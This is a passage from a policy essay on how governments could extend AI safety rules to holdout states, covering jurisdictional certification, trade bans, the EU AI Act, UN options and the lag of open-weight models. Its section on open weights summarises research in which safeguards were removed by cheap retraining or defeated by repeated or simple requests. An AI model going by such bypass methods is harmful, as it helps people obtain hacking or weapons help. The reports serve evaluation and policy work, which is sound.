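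## How pressure on holdouts could be applied to AI

Governments need a rule on AI themselves before they can press holdouts to follow it, and in 2026 few have one that binds the companies building the models. Under the most detailed plan for spreading such a rule, from 2023, an international body would approve or reject each country's whole system of AI regulation, and the approved countries would stop trading in AI and chips with the rest. This could probably persuade a middle-sized trading country to join, but it would do much less to persuade China, and it could hardly start without the United States.

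### Few duties on model builders

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reviews the laws, official guidance and strategies of twenty jurisdictions that matter as markets or regulators but have no frontier developer of their own. The twenty include Japan, France, Britain, Kenya, Peru and the European Union itself. At the end of July 2026, only 22% of the provisions identified were in binding law.

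Testing matters most for misuse, because a government that never has a model tested will not know whether the model can help someone make a weapon. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on testing and verification. Six are in binding law, and only two of those place a duty on the company that built the model. These are in the EU AI Act and South Korea's AI Framework Act, although the survey's summary attributes such a duty only to the EU. Ninety of the 136 provide for organisations to assess themselves.

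Eleven of the twenty have an official body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities only when companies choose to submit them. Absolute bans rarely cover help with biological or chemical weapons, and 27 of the 39 specify no way of detecting a breach.

The 22% probably understates how much companies obey, since a country that publishes long guidance documents gets a low share regardless of its laws. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies there understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". This pressure works on companies that deal with the ministry every month, but a foreign laboratory that has never dealt with the ministry can ignore its guidance.

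### The Paris Call

The survey leaves out the United States and China, and neither country's leader signed the newest international declaration, the Paris Call for AI safety and security. The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it on 9 November 2026. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* lists four civil society groups and ten companies that signed with them, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face. Others can still join.

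In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), the signatories say that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. They promise outside testing "where appropriate", shared alerts about serious incidents and ways to shut systems down, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The French group CeSIA complained that the call lacks enforcement power, Stanciuc reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

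Google and Meta did not sign the declaration, and neither did the Chinese companies behind GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Hugging Face may be the most useful signatory, since people download both models from its website, but the declaration is voluntary and does not oblige it to remove anything. Britain did not sign either, though Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reports that Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027. An agreement there would at least include the United States and China, the two governments that matter most.

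### The EU AI Act outside Europe

The EU AI Act, the strongest binding rule on model developers, applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. A company from outside the EU usually has to appoint a representative there. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk. The developer must then test it for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, protect the weights from theft and report serious incidents.

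Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict sales of the developer's model in the EU.

Developers of open-source models do not have to write the technical documentation or appoint a representative unless the model poses systemic risk. Kimi K3 probably does, and the Commission can also classify a model as posing systemic risk based on its capabilities. Moonshot therefore has duties under European law if it offers K3 to Europeans, and a reason to comply if it wants European customers.

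Researchers disagree about whether such duties improve models elsewhere, and Schwab and colleagues summarise both positions. One view is that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give only Europeans the full risk documents, because paperwork is cheap compared with training. The other is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for these models change the model itself, and that a separate version for each market would cost too much. The second view is more convincing for open weights, because any safety improvement made to the published file for Europeans reaches everyone who downloads it.

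But a developer can also choose not to offer a model in the EU. In 2024 Meta's licence for its Llama 3.2 vision models gave no rights to people or companies based in the EU. A law-abiding firm in Munich could not use the models, but a criminal there could ignore the licence and download a copy.

The Act is weakest against a publisher who wants nothing from Europe. Someone could train a dangerous model in a permissive state and post the weights under a false name. That publisher would have no representative to summon and no sales to lose, and the Commission could not collect a fine of €15 million from someone it could not identify. It could press websites to take the file down, but people could still share copies. Only the state where the training took place could have prevented the release, so the pressure has to reach that state's government.

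### Certifying states instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) proposed in *International Governance of Civilian AI* that states create an International AI Organization to set minimum standards and decide which governments meet them. Under this system, called jurisdictional certification, the organization would approve or reject a state's whole regulatory system, and states that failed would face trade consequences.

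Aviation already works roughly like this. A United Nations agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization, audits how well each government supervises its airlines. If American regulators find a government's supervision inadequate, they can keep that country's airlines out of the United States. An airline can therefore lose its route to New York because its government employs too few inspectors, even if the airline's pilots are excellent.

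Under the AI version, a state would have to license large training runs, the companies that carry them out and large data centres. Trager and colleagues suggest, for example, thresholds of 10²⁴ operations for a model and 1,000 advanced chips for a data centre. Data centres would refuse to serve unlicensed developers. The organisation would judge both whether the state has these laws and whether it enforces them, much as FATF does with money laundering.

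Those example figures leave a gap. A data centre with exactly 1,000 H100s would not need a licence, yet it could perform about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second in a real training run. It would reach the threshold for a model in

10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁷) = 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days

The developer would still need a licence, but the data centre would not have to report an unlicensed developer. Trager and colleagues expected regulators to adjust the thresholds as training methods improved.

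Two trade bans would give states a reason to seek certification. Members would refuse to import goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, or to export chips and other AI inputs to those states. In the strongest version, a state would have to write both bans into its own law to be certified. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack present the import ban as one of the standards for certification and the export ban as a possible second.

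Making the bans a condition of membership deals with a common weakness of sanctions. A government that punishes a rule-breaker loses trade, so each government would rather leave the punishing to others. Under this condition, a member that stopped enforcing the bans would lose its own certificate and face the bans itself.

National regulators would still supervise their own companies, so the organisation's staff would not need to see how OpenAI or DeepSeek trains its models. This should make the plan easier for the leading states to accept than one that relied on international inspectors.

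### One holdout

An imaginary country called Norland has 40,000 H100s and a laboratory that publishes powerful models without testing them. Norland exports machine tools to the founding members (the United States, the EU, Japan and Britain). The organisation examines Norland's laws, finds no licensing system and refuses to certify it.

Nvidia then has to stop selling chips to Norland, but the 40,000 chips already there keep working. They could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 72 days, or five such runs a year. The export ban doesn't reduce what Norland can do now, but it hurts more each year as Norland's chips age and its competitors buy better ones.

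The import ban does not matter to the laboratory either, because it gives its models away. It matters a great deal to the machine-tool makers, because their engineers design the tools with a Norlandic model and members no longer accept tools made that way. The companies cannot switch to an American model, because members may not export those to uncertified states. They must design without AI, find customers elsewhere or persuade their government to change the law. The grey list is supposed to cause the same kind of domestic lobbying among banks.

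Suppose Norland gives in and passes a licensing law. It has few people who can inspect an AI company, so it asks the organisation to do the monitoring, a service included in Trager and colleagues' proposal, and leaves the penalties to its own courts. Once certified, Norland can buy chips again. It must also apply both bans to the remaining holdouts, so they lose the Norlandic market too. The models that the laboratory has already published stay in circulation.

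### How a small club grows or collapses

The founders hope that each new member makes staying out more expensive for everyone else. Whether this happens depends on how large the club is at the start. In the example below, the founders have 45% of the world market for goods made with AI, and each outsider joins once the club's share is large enough to hurt it:

| Outsider | Its share of the market | Joins when the club has |
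|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 40% |
| B | 5% | 50% |
| C | 10% | 55% |
| D | 20% | 80% |

A joins at once and takes the club to 51%. That is enough for B to join, which takes it to 56%, and then C, which takes it to 66%. D stays out because the club never reaches 80%. If the founders had started with 35%, nobody would have joined.

The process can also reverse. If a founder with 25% of the market leaves the club of 66%, the club falls to 41%. B and C no longer have enough reason to stay, so they leave and the club falls to 26%. A then leaves too, and the remaining founders have 20%. The numbers are invented, but Trager and colleagues acknowledge the danger that a key state's departure could set off such a cascade. The risk is serious, since the United States dropped its support for the campaign against tax havens in 2001 and won an exemption from the global minimum tax in 2026.

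### Finding the AI in a machine tool

Customs officers can look for a broken part in a machine, but they cannot see which AI model helped design it. Trager and colleagues compare the problem to certifying timber. Nobody can tell from a plank whether it came from a well-managed forest, so auditors follow the paperwork from the forest to the shop. Trager and colleagues admit that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export controls would have to develop further.

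Requiring makers to declare that they used only certified AI models would probably work for a product that consists mainly of AI, such as a translation app, because its maker knows which model it uses. It would work badly for a tractor, whose maker may buy parts from 300 suppliers. An engineer at any of them might have asked an uncertified model for help with a calculation. The maker could collect a declaration from each supplier, but nobody could check them.

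The ban would also affect companies inside the club, because Trager and colleagues would apply it to products sold at home as well as to imports. Many American start-ups build on Chinese open-weight models. If China were uncertified, they would have to replace those models or leave the market. They would presumably lobby as hard as Norland's exporters, but against the ban.

A narrower ban on AI services and on products that run an uncertified model would be much easier to enforce. But it would spare Norland's machine-tool makers, whose tools contain no AI, and they were the ones pressuring the government.

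### Trade law

World Trade Organization rules normally forbid members to discriminate between one another's goods, but allow exceptions to protect life, health and essential security interests. Trager and colleagues expect the bans they propose would have to pass a necessity test. Judges would weigh how important the aim is, how much the ban contributes to it, how far it restricts trade and whether a milder measure is reasonably available. They think the bans would probably pass if they reduced the risk.

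A WTO dispute over shrimp suggests where the bans would be vulnerable. In the 1990s the United States banned shrimp from countries whose fishing rules it had not certified as protecting sea turtles. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body accepted the ban's aim but ruled against the way it was applied, partly because it excluded shrimp caught with turtle-safe nets if the boat's country was not certified. The United States then agreed to certify any comparably effective programme, and the Appellate Body upheld the revised ban in 2001.

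A careful laboratory in Norland would be in the same position as the careful shrimp boats. The club could let individual companies apply for approval, which would help in court. But then Norland's best exporters could get approved and stop lobbying for a better law.

Trade law is unlikely to stop a determined club from pressuring holdouts. The WTO's Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since the end of 2019 because the United States has blocked appointments to it, so a member that loses a case can block the ruling indefinitely by appealing. For the same reason, trade law offers the club little protection if a holdout retaliates.

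### A great power outside the club

China can retaliate far more effectively than Norland. In 2025 it answered American tariffs and technology controls by restricting exports of rare-earth metals, which carmakers and electronics companies need. The United States suspended some of its measures in the truce that followed. A ban on every Chinese product that AI helped to make would cover a large part of China's exports and invite a much stronger response.

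The chip ban would put little extra pressure on China, which is already under American chip controls and still has enough chips for dangerous training. China could also form its own club. It has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, and a country that failed to get a certificate from the first club might seek an easier one there, as shipowners register their ships in countries with looser rules.

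The United States would be an even bigger problem as a holdout. Without American cooperation, the club could not stop Nvidia from selling chips, though the Netherlands and Taiwan could still restrict other parts of the supply chain. Members would also have to give up American AI, which few companies would accept. Trager and colleagues propose giving the leading AI states a larger say in the organisation to keep them in it. This may well be necessary, but then the states with the most dangerous models would help to judge their own compliance. FATF never put the United States on its list, even though the country allowed anonymous companies for years.

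### Models that an army trains

The plan covers only civilian AI, so it excludes models that states build under their direct authority for purposes such as defence and intelligence. Trager and colleagues argue that arms control is slow, that private companies lead the field, and that civilian rules could be a step toward military ones. Those are good reasons to start with companies. The EU AI Act has the same gap for military AI, and Schwab and colleagues found similar exclusions in many of the twenty jurisdictions they studied.

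A government could use the exclusion to escape the rules. Norland could move its laboratory into the defence ministry, train the same model there and keep its certificate. Ordinary criminals would not get the model if it stayed secret, but thieves or a disloyal employee might copy the weights, and a model that an army has trained to attack computer networks would be worth more to them than most civilian models. The organisation could at least require states to protect military weights to the same standard as companies, although it would have no way to check whether they did.

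### What the excluded states would want

The threat of exclusion works better on a country that also gains something by joining. Schwab and colleagues note that many governments are more concerned about getting a fair share of AI's benefits than about its risks. These governments want chips, skilled people and models that work in their own languages. If a rule subjected them to inspections and offered nothing in return, it would look like an attempt by rich countries to keep their lead.

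Trager and colleagues respond by proposing help with sharing safe AI technology, board seats for states without advanced AI, and a monitoring service that should cost a state less than building its own agency. Access to chips would probably matter most. Certification could include a promise that members will not later cut off supplies for unrelated political reasons. In June 2026, the US government cut off foreigners' access to two American models with almost no warning. Many governments would therefore make some concessions for such a promise, though they would also have good reason to doubt it.

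### The proposal since 2023

No government has created the organisation. Trager and colleagues wanted a global summit to start the process and states to settle the organisation's structure within six months. The first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, ended with a declaration about shared risks. Researchers still cite the idea, for instance in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), which proposes a conditional treaty.

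Belfield (2024) developed the chip half of the plan in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Under his Secure Chips Agreement, members would sell large quantities of the best chips only to states that an international agency had found to follow its safeguards. He argues that members would not want to supply a "compute haven", a state that attracts developers with lax rules as a tax haven attracts money. This version avoids having to trace AI in products such as tractors, and it needs the cooperation of only the few countries that make the chips and the machines used to produce them.

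Belfield expects China would probably stay outside the agency, and he lists smuggling, resentment in the Gulf states and complaints of unfairness as risks. He considered smuggling small in 2024, but later estimates of hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips make that look too optimistic. His plan also assumes that dangerous training will keep needing enormous numbers of the newest chips. He says his case would be much weaker if better methods reduced that need.

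Shankar suggests in *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a Model for the G7* that the G7 could expand its 2023 code of conduct for AI developers as it once expanded FATF. Listed countries might be penalised with less access to advanced AI or cloud computing. He recognises that the G7 would first have to agree on AI policy and data protection. An AI grey list would also have no equivalent of the banks that put pressure on countries listed by FATF, because a cloud company loses nothing by serving a customer in a listed country unless some government penalises it.

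American policy has moved closest to the export half of the plan, but with different aims. The November 2026 rule on data centres concerns Chinese customers and smuggling, so a country cannot escape it by passing a good law on AI safety.

One of Trager's co-authors, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, later co-led a report with a very different emphasis, the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being* (2025). Its contributors, many of whom work for Chinese institutions, argue that export controls have not effectively held back the spread of AI and leave less room for cooperation, and they want a system centred on the United Nations. The report has too many contributors to show Ó hÉigeartaigh's own views, but it suggests that Beijing would be hostile to a plan built on denying chips.

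### The ozone treaty's trade ban

The Montreal Protocol is the best evidence that a trade ban can help bring in every state. The 1987 treaty was made to phase out CFCs, chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that destroy the ozone layer. Members had to ban CFC imports from non-members, then CFC exports to them, and later imports from them of listed products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. Non-members that proved they were following the rules could be exempted from the bans. By 2009, every member of the United Nations had joined.

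The treaty took effect only after at least 11 states, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it. This meant that no country had to take the first step alone, and that the group was large enough from the start for its trade ban to hurt countries outside it. An AI treaty could have a similar condition based on computing power, but it could not take effect without the United States, which has about three-quarters of the world's total.

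The ban was only one reason countries joined. Chemical companies were developing substitutes, and poorer countries had an extra ten years to comply. In 1990 the richer members also agreed to pay poorer members' additional costs of complying through a special fund. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Both had objected to giving up cheap chemicals to solve a problem that rich countries had mostly caused, and the money seems to have mattered to them at least as much as the threat of the ban.

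The treaty's members also considered banning goods made with CFCs but no longer containing any, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. In 1993 they decided that this was not feasible. A machine tool designed with an uncertified model raises the same problem, because no laboratory test of the tool will show that the model was used. This is a strong reason to begin with the narrower ban on products that run such a model.

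Cheating on the ozone treaty also leaves evidence in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again. A secret AI training run, by contrast, releases nothing that a monitoring station on another continent could measure.

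### A rule from the Security Council

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, but the United Nations Security Council can bind every UN member with a single vote, without ratification by national parliaments. It did so in April 2004 with resolution 1540, after investigators exposed A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani scientist who sold nuclear technology to several countries. The resolution orders all states to make it illegal for terrorists and other non-state actors to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also guard the relevant materials and control their export.

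Part of the resolution may already apply to AI. States must prohibit people from assisting a non-state actor who tries to make such weapons, which would presumably cover knowingly supplying a model for the purpose. The duty to control exports extends to technology on national control lists that could help to design a weapon. If governments put the weights of a model with dangerous biological abilities on those lists, they could argue that other states have to control such weights too. Other states would surely dispute this reading, because nobody had such models in mind in 2004.

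Formal coverage has not produced equal enforcement. More than 180 states have reported to the committee that oversees the resolution, but many still have incomplete laws or few people to apply them. The committee can request information and arrange help for a state that falls behind, but it cannot penalize it. Some governments also objected in 2004 that fifteen states were making law for everyone else.

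A Security Council resolution on AI misuse would need nine of fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France, so the Council could not bind the United States or China, the two leading AI states, against their will. Resolution 1540 passed unanimously because it required the five permanent members to keep weapons from terrorists but did not restrict their own arsenals. A resolution on AI misuse could follow the same pattern and require every state to license large training runs, protect dangerous model weights and punish people who supply them to terrorists.

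A binding UN Security Council resolution is more plausible than it sounds. Trager and colleagues point out that all five permanent members have an interest in keeping smaller actors from threatening them with open models, and China's commerce ministry gave a similar reason for its draft controls. But China or the United States could veto any resolution that restricted its own companies' releases, so the final text might bind Norland without restricting a future model like Kimi K3. Russia has little computing power but could still use its veto to demand concessions on an unrelated issue.

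The veto also affects what happens after adoption. To punish a state that ignored the rule, the Council would normally have to pass another resolution, and any permanent member could protect an ally by voting against it. In 2024 Russia used its veto to end the work of the experts who monitored sanctions on North Korea. Any permanent member could also block repeal or amendment, so the rule would be durable but hard to update. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations written into the text could be badly out of date within four years, so the Council would have to let a technical committee change it.

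## Whether open weights make universal coverage pointless

A binding rule on every state can stop or delay the release of more capable models, though it cannot delete those that people have already downloaded. Some critics conclude that universal coverage is pointless, because somebody will eventually publish a dangerous model and no treaty can take it back. Even then, a delay of a few months may be enough if defenders use it to fix what that model would attack.

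### A release cannot be undone

When the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company could switch them off because the weights were on its own servers. If it had published the weights, it could not have switched off the copies other people had downloaded.

Refusals are also easy to remove. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers retrained a closed OpenAI model to ignore its safeguards for less than 20 cents, using a service OpenAI sold, and did the same to an open model. He infers that restricting open weights does not address the deeper problem. But OpenAI can inspect the data its customers use for retraining and close their accounts, and nobody has that control over a downloaded model.

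Many people who want to misuse an open model would not need to retrain it. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes getting past the occasional refusals of DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, by repeating the request a few times. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that simple techniques defeated the safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and they say the same techniques failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models.

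Because a release is permanent, a single lapse by one government can do lasting damage. In the earlier illustration of ten capable states, the relevant figure is therefore the 13% chance that none of them lapses in ten years, rather than the 82% chance that none lapses in a single year.

### Public models and future ones

No treaty can withdraw GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, according to Gomes, and many users now upload altered versions of other people's models. If Hugging Face deleted a dangerous model, people who had already downloaded it could upload it somewhere else.

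Old models can become more dangerous. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, warned that new techniques might suddenly make public models much better at hacking. For example, a better program for directing a model through a long attack would work with weights that people downloaded a year earlier.

A rule can still affect future models, because somebody has to train them and then decide to publish them. How much this matters depends on what closed models can do that public ones cannot. In July 2026 the difference was large. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint test by the UK's AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), using 41 real flaws in the part of Chrome that runs websites' code. The best closed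 models developed attacks that could take over the target for an average of 20 flaws, while Kimi K3, a public model, did so for none.

The difference shrank quickly. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, and Fasano and colleagues found that it could build complete attacks on its own. In April, Anthropic had described this ability as new when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Mythos model that it gave only to selected defenders. A rule in force in April might have kept the ability from the public, but a rule adopted in September would have been too late to do so.

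### How far open models trail

In July 2026, AISI published an estimate of the capability lag. It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 70 short hacking tasks. A data analyst might manage the easiest tasks, while the hardest usually require ten years of security experience. Each model got five attempts at each task. AISI then looked for an older closed model with a similar success rate and counted the months between the two releases.

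GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On this test, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months. It had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

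AISI gives less weight to the network result because it has only a few such networks. The networks also have no security staff trying to stop the attack, so real companies would be harder to break into. But AISI did not try to get the best possible performance out of the open models. It also warned that the estimate did not predict whether open models would soon match the jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April.

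Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a newer figure based on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, where GLM-5.3 is the best open-weight model. The figure does not show that the lag has grown since July, because it comes from a different test and may use a different starting date. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the gap in late October, about two months after GLM-5.3's release. If Barry counted the same way, the lag on the day of release was closer to four or five months.

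The gap between open and closed models depends on the date from which it is counted back. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap with an index of general ability. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model matched a score that a closed model had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December no better open model had appeared, so the gap had grown to 93 days. The 64-day figure matters most to defenders, because attackers get the model on release day.

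Other estimates of the lag in general ability vary. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates the lag from the length of tasks models can complete.

| Source | What it measures | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Hacking tasks and simulated networks | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Hacking, on Epoch AI's index | 6–7 months |
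| CAISI | General ability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| Raschka | General ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release |

Mozilla found that the length of tasks that open models can handle was doubling every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. That seems unlikely, partly because open developers learn from the closed models they are trying to match.

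All of these estimates measure the lag from the public release of a closed model. Raschka notes that companies may reach the same scores earlier with private models, and a company that lets defenders use a private model gives them extra time. The lag is best known for hacking. None of the estimates covers biology, where misuse may be worst, and AISI says that its results do not carry over to other fields, so the lag in biology is largely unknown.

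### Safeguards that survive retraining

A developer could also try to publish a model that nobody can easily make dangerous. Training the model to refuse is not enough, because the knowledge stays in the weights and a little retraining brings it out again. In 2025 researchers from AISI and the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI instead removed documents about dangerous biology from the training data and trained several models of about 7 billion parameters on the rest. These models contained much less knowledge of the subject, lost hardly any general ability and withstood far more retraining than models with earlier kinds of protection.

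The result is encouraging, but a filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt. The models were also about a hundredth the size of GLM-5.2, and a larger model might infer some of what the developer had removed. Filtering suits biology because a model trained on little information about pathogens can still be useful to most people. It would work poorly against hacking, since a model that can repair a software flaw can usually exploit it too.

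*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) looks for a path between open and closed models. Their shorter article, *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, argues for combining technical safeguards with new standards and better preparation by society. Durable safeguards would make such standards much easier to accept, because a government could require filtering instead of banning publication. But a developer in a permissive state can skip the filtering, so these safeguards do not remove the need for coverage.

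### What the law can reach after publication

Governments can still pressure the companies that distribute and run a published model. An American order could make Hugging Face take one down. Lawfare mentions the idea of making companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has said sanctions are "on the table". Such measures would deter companies and casual users, but a determined criminal could get a copy from a foreign website or a file-sharing network.

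The size of the best models gives governments more influence. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. If each takes half a byte, the weights fill 1.4 trillion bytes, while an H100 chip has 80 billion bytes of memory. Just holding the model therefore takes

1.4 × 10¹² ÷ (8 × 10¹⁰) = 17.5, so at least 18 chips

Eighteen chips cost about $900,000 at the smugglers' price of about $50,000 each, including the server. Most people who want to use K3 will rent access from a company that runs it. The company can log requests, refuse them and check who its customers are. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that firms providing access are often the best placed to deal with misuse.

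But renting is cheap, and people can always rent from a careless company in another country. AISI estimated that one attempt at its simulated network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Smaller models run on ordinary computers, where no company sees the requests. Toner adds that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming laptop a couple of years later.

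Khawam argues that export controls can still work after a model's weights are published, if they are applied at the right chokepoints. If so, large collections of chips seem the most promising chokepoint, because a government can stop a shipment of chips but not a download. A rule like the American one of November 2026 could require data centres abroad to keep records and cut off customers who use a model for attacks.

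Law-abiding companies are the easiest to regulate but are rarely the ones that misuse models. Gomes describes a related gap in European law. Someone who alters a published model takes on a developer's duties only if the change is significant, and removing the model's refusals takes far too little computing power to count as significant.

### An exemption for published weights

WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) explains that the US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 controlled the weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, but exempted weights that the developer had published. A company might therefore have needed a licence to send unpublished weights to a customer in Brazil, but could have published the same weights without one. The US government has since repealed most of that rule, but American export law still exempts most technology that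 is freely available to the public.

American open-weight models are also reportedly exempt from the Trump administration's voluntary safety review of frontier models (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). Open models need review more than closed ones, because a developer can correct a mistake in a closed model after release but not in an open one. Tech Policy Press opposes banning open models but argues that their developers should have to reduce risks as other developers do. This position is sensible and would still allow most open models to be released.

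Export controls on open models would fit the problem less well than a test before publication, with a power to forbid release. Just Security argues that export controls would end open access by forcing developers to check who their users are, and would still do little about domestic misuse. A test before publication would apply to dangerous models wherever their users lived.

### The free-speech objection

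Any American requirement to get a licence before publishing weights would face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued the US government because it required him to get a licence before publishing encryption code. A federal appeals panel ruled in his favour in 1999. The court withdrew that ruling so that it could rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules before the rehearing took place.

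Other mathematicians could read Bernstein's code and learn from it, but nobody can read billions of model weights to find out what the developer wanted to express. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections anyway. In other fields, such protections have included narrow criteria, quick decisions and prompt court review.

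If American courts treated publishing weights as protected speech, the United States could become a permissive jurisdiction, and no trade ban could change that because a treaty cannot override the Constitution. The government might still win a case about a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, but a general ban on large open models would be much harder to defend.

### Whether bans stop only the law-abiding

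The common objection that criminals will ignore restrictions is strong against a ban on downloading or using a model, but much weaker against a ban on publishing one. An extortion gang would ignore such a ban on downloading or use, even if a careful company obeyed it. But the gang cannot train a leading model, so it depends on a large company with investors, employees and thousands of chips to publish one. If that company obeys a ban on publishing, the gang cannot download its model.

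The objection is stronger if a company in a permissive state can publish instead. In that case, the problem is that the ban covers too few countries. Another Just Security article makes the same point, arguing that closing down American open-weight development would push users worldwide towards Chinese models without slowing China's progress. China's draft export controls suggest that it might restrict its own releases too, which would leave users with fewer alternatives.

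The Knight First Amendment Institute objects to how much effort it would take to enforce such a ban everywhere. Stopping the spread of nuclear weapons has taken decades of diplomacy, international inspections and even military confrontation, even though bomb-makers depend on enriched uranium, which governments can control. AI depends on nothing that is as easy to control. Chips come closest, but controlling them will become less effective every year as training requirements fall.

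### Use that moves out of sight

Gomes argues that restricting access can reduce what authorities see more than it reduces the danger. He expects people who lose access to an official service to turn to informal channels or foreign providers. He cites a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity managers, 69% of whom suspected or knew that employees were using AI tools their organisation had banned. He would rather allow wide access and build checks into the hardware that runs the models.

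The survey shows that people get around inconvenient rules when an alternative is easily available online, but it is weak evidence on whether they could find an equivalent to an unpublished model. If every capable state prevented the next GLM from being published, some users would go back to the previous version, which would be easier to defend against.

Gomes's argument works better against shutting people out of closed services. The June order did this, and it gave foreign programmers a reason to switch from Fable 5 to GLM-5.2. Governments that want to keep misuse visible should therefore restrict the publication of weights before they restrict access to monitored services.

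### Toner's alternative

Toner agrees that AI could help terrorists and criminals do enormous harm, but she thinks nonproliferation, meaning indefinitely preventing dangerous models from spreading, is the wrong answer. She was responding to a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted governments to track advanced chips, secure the weights of dangerous models and require safeguards.

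Toner's argument depends on what a government wants to control. If it wants to watch the most advanced models, it can concentrate on the few developers with the largest computing clusters. But misuse usually requires a fixed level of ability, such as enough to help a novice attack a power grid, and the cost of reaching any fixed level falls quickly. She asks readers to imagine that a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective.

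She would use the lag as an "adaptation buffer", a period when defenders know what criminals will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. She suggests preparing for hacking by training the companies that run power and water systems, putting the best models into defensive software and planning for recovery after a large attack. Her suggestions for biological weapons are to screen orders for synthetic DNA, develop vaccines that work against many viruses, stockpile protective equipment and monitor disease.

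Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues made a similar case a year earlier in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They argue that controlling which AI systems people develop and how those systems spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and that such control blocks good uses along with bad ones. Adaptation means reducing the harm that a given ability does once it has spread.

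Toner does not claim that this will be enough. She is pessimistic about what happens if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years. She also supports limited efforts to delay the spread of dangerous abilities, because delay gives defenders more time.

That concession brings her close to the case for universal coverage. How long defenders have depends on when the first capable developer publishes, so the delay is a weakest-link good. If nine states hold back a model for a year and the tenth permits its release after two months, defenders everywhere get two months. Toner's plan requires less from an agreement than permanent nonproliferation would, but it still requires nearly every capable state to keep to the delay.

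### An example with a six-month lag

Suppose a company releases a closed model that can find serious flaws in widely used software. Defenders get access on the first day and need four months to find the flaws and install repairs. The time to spare is

lag − repair time

If defenders need four months to secure their systems and an open-weight model matches the closed one after six months, they finish two months before attackers can use that model. If a permissive state allows the release after only two months, attackers have two months in which some systems are still vulnerable.

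| Lag | Time defenders need | Result |
|---|---|---|
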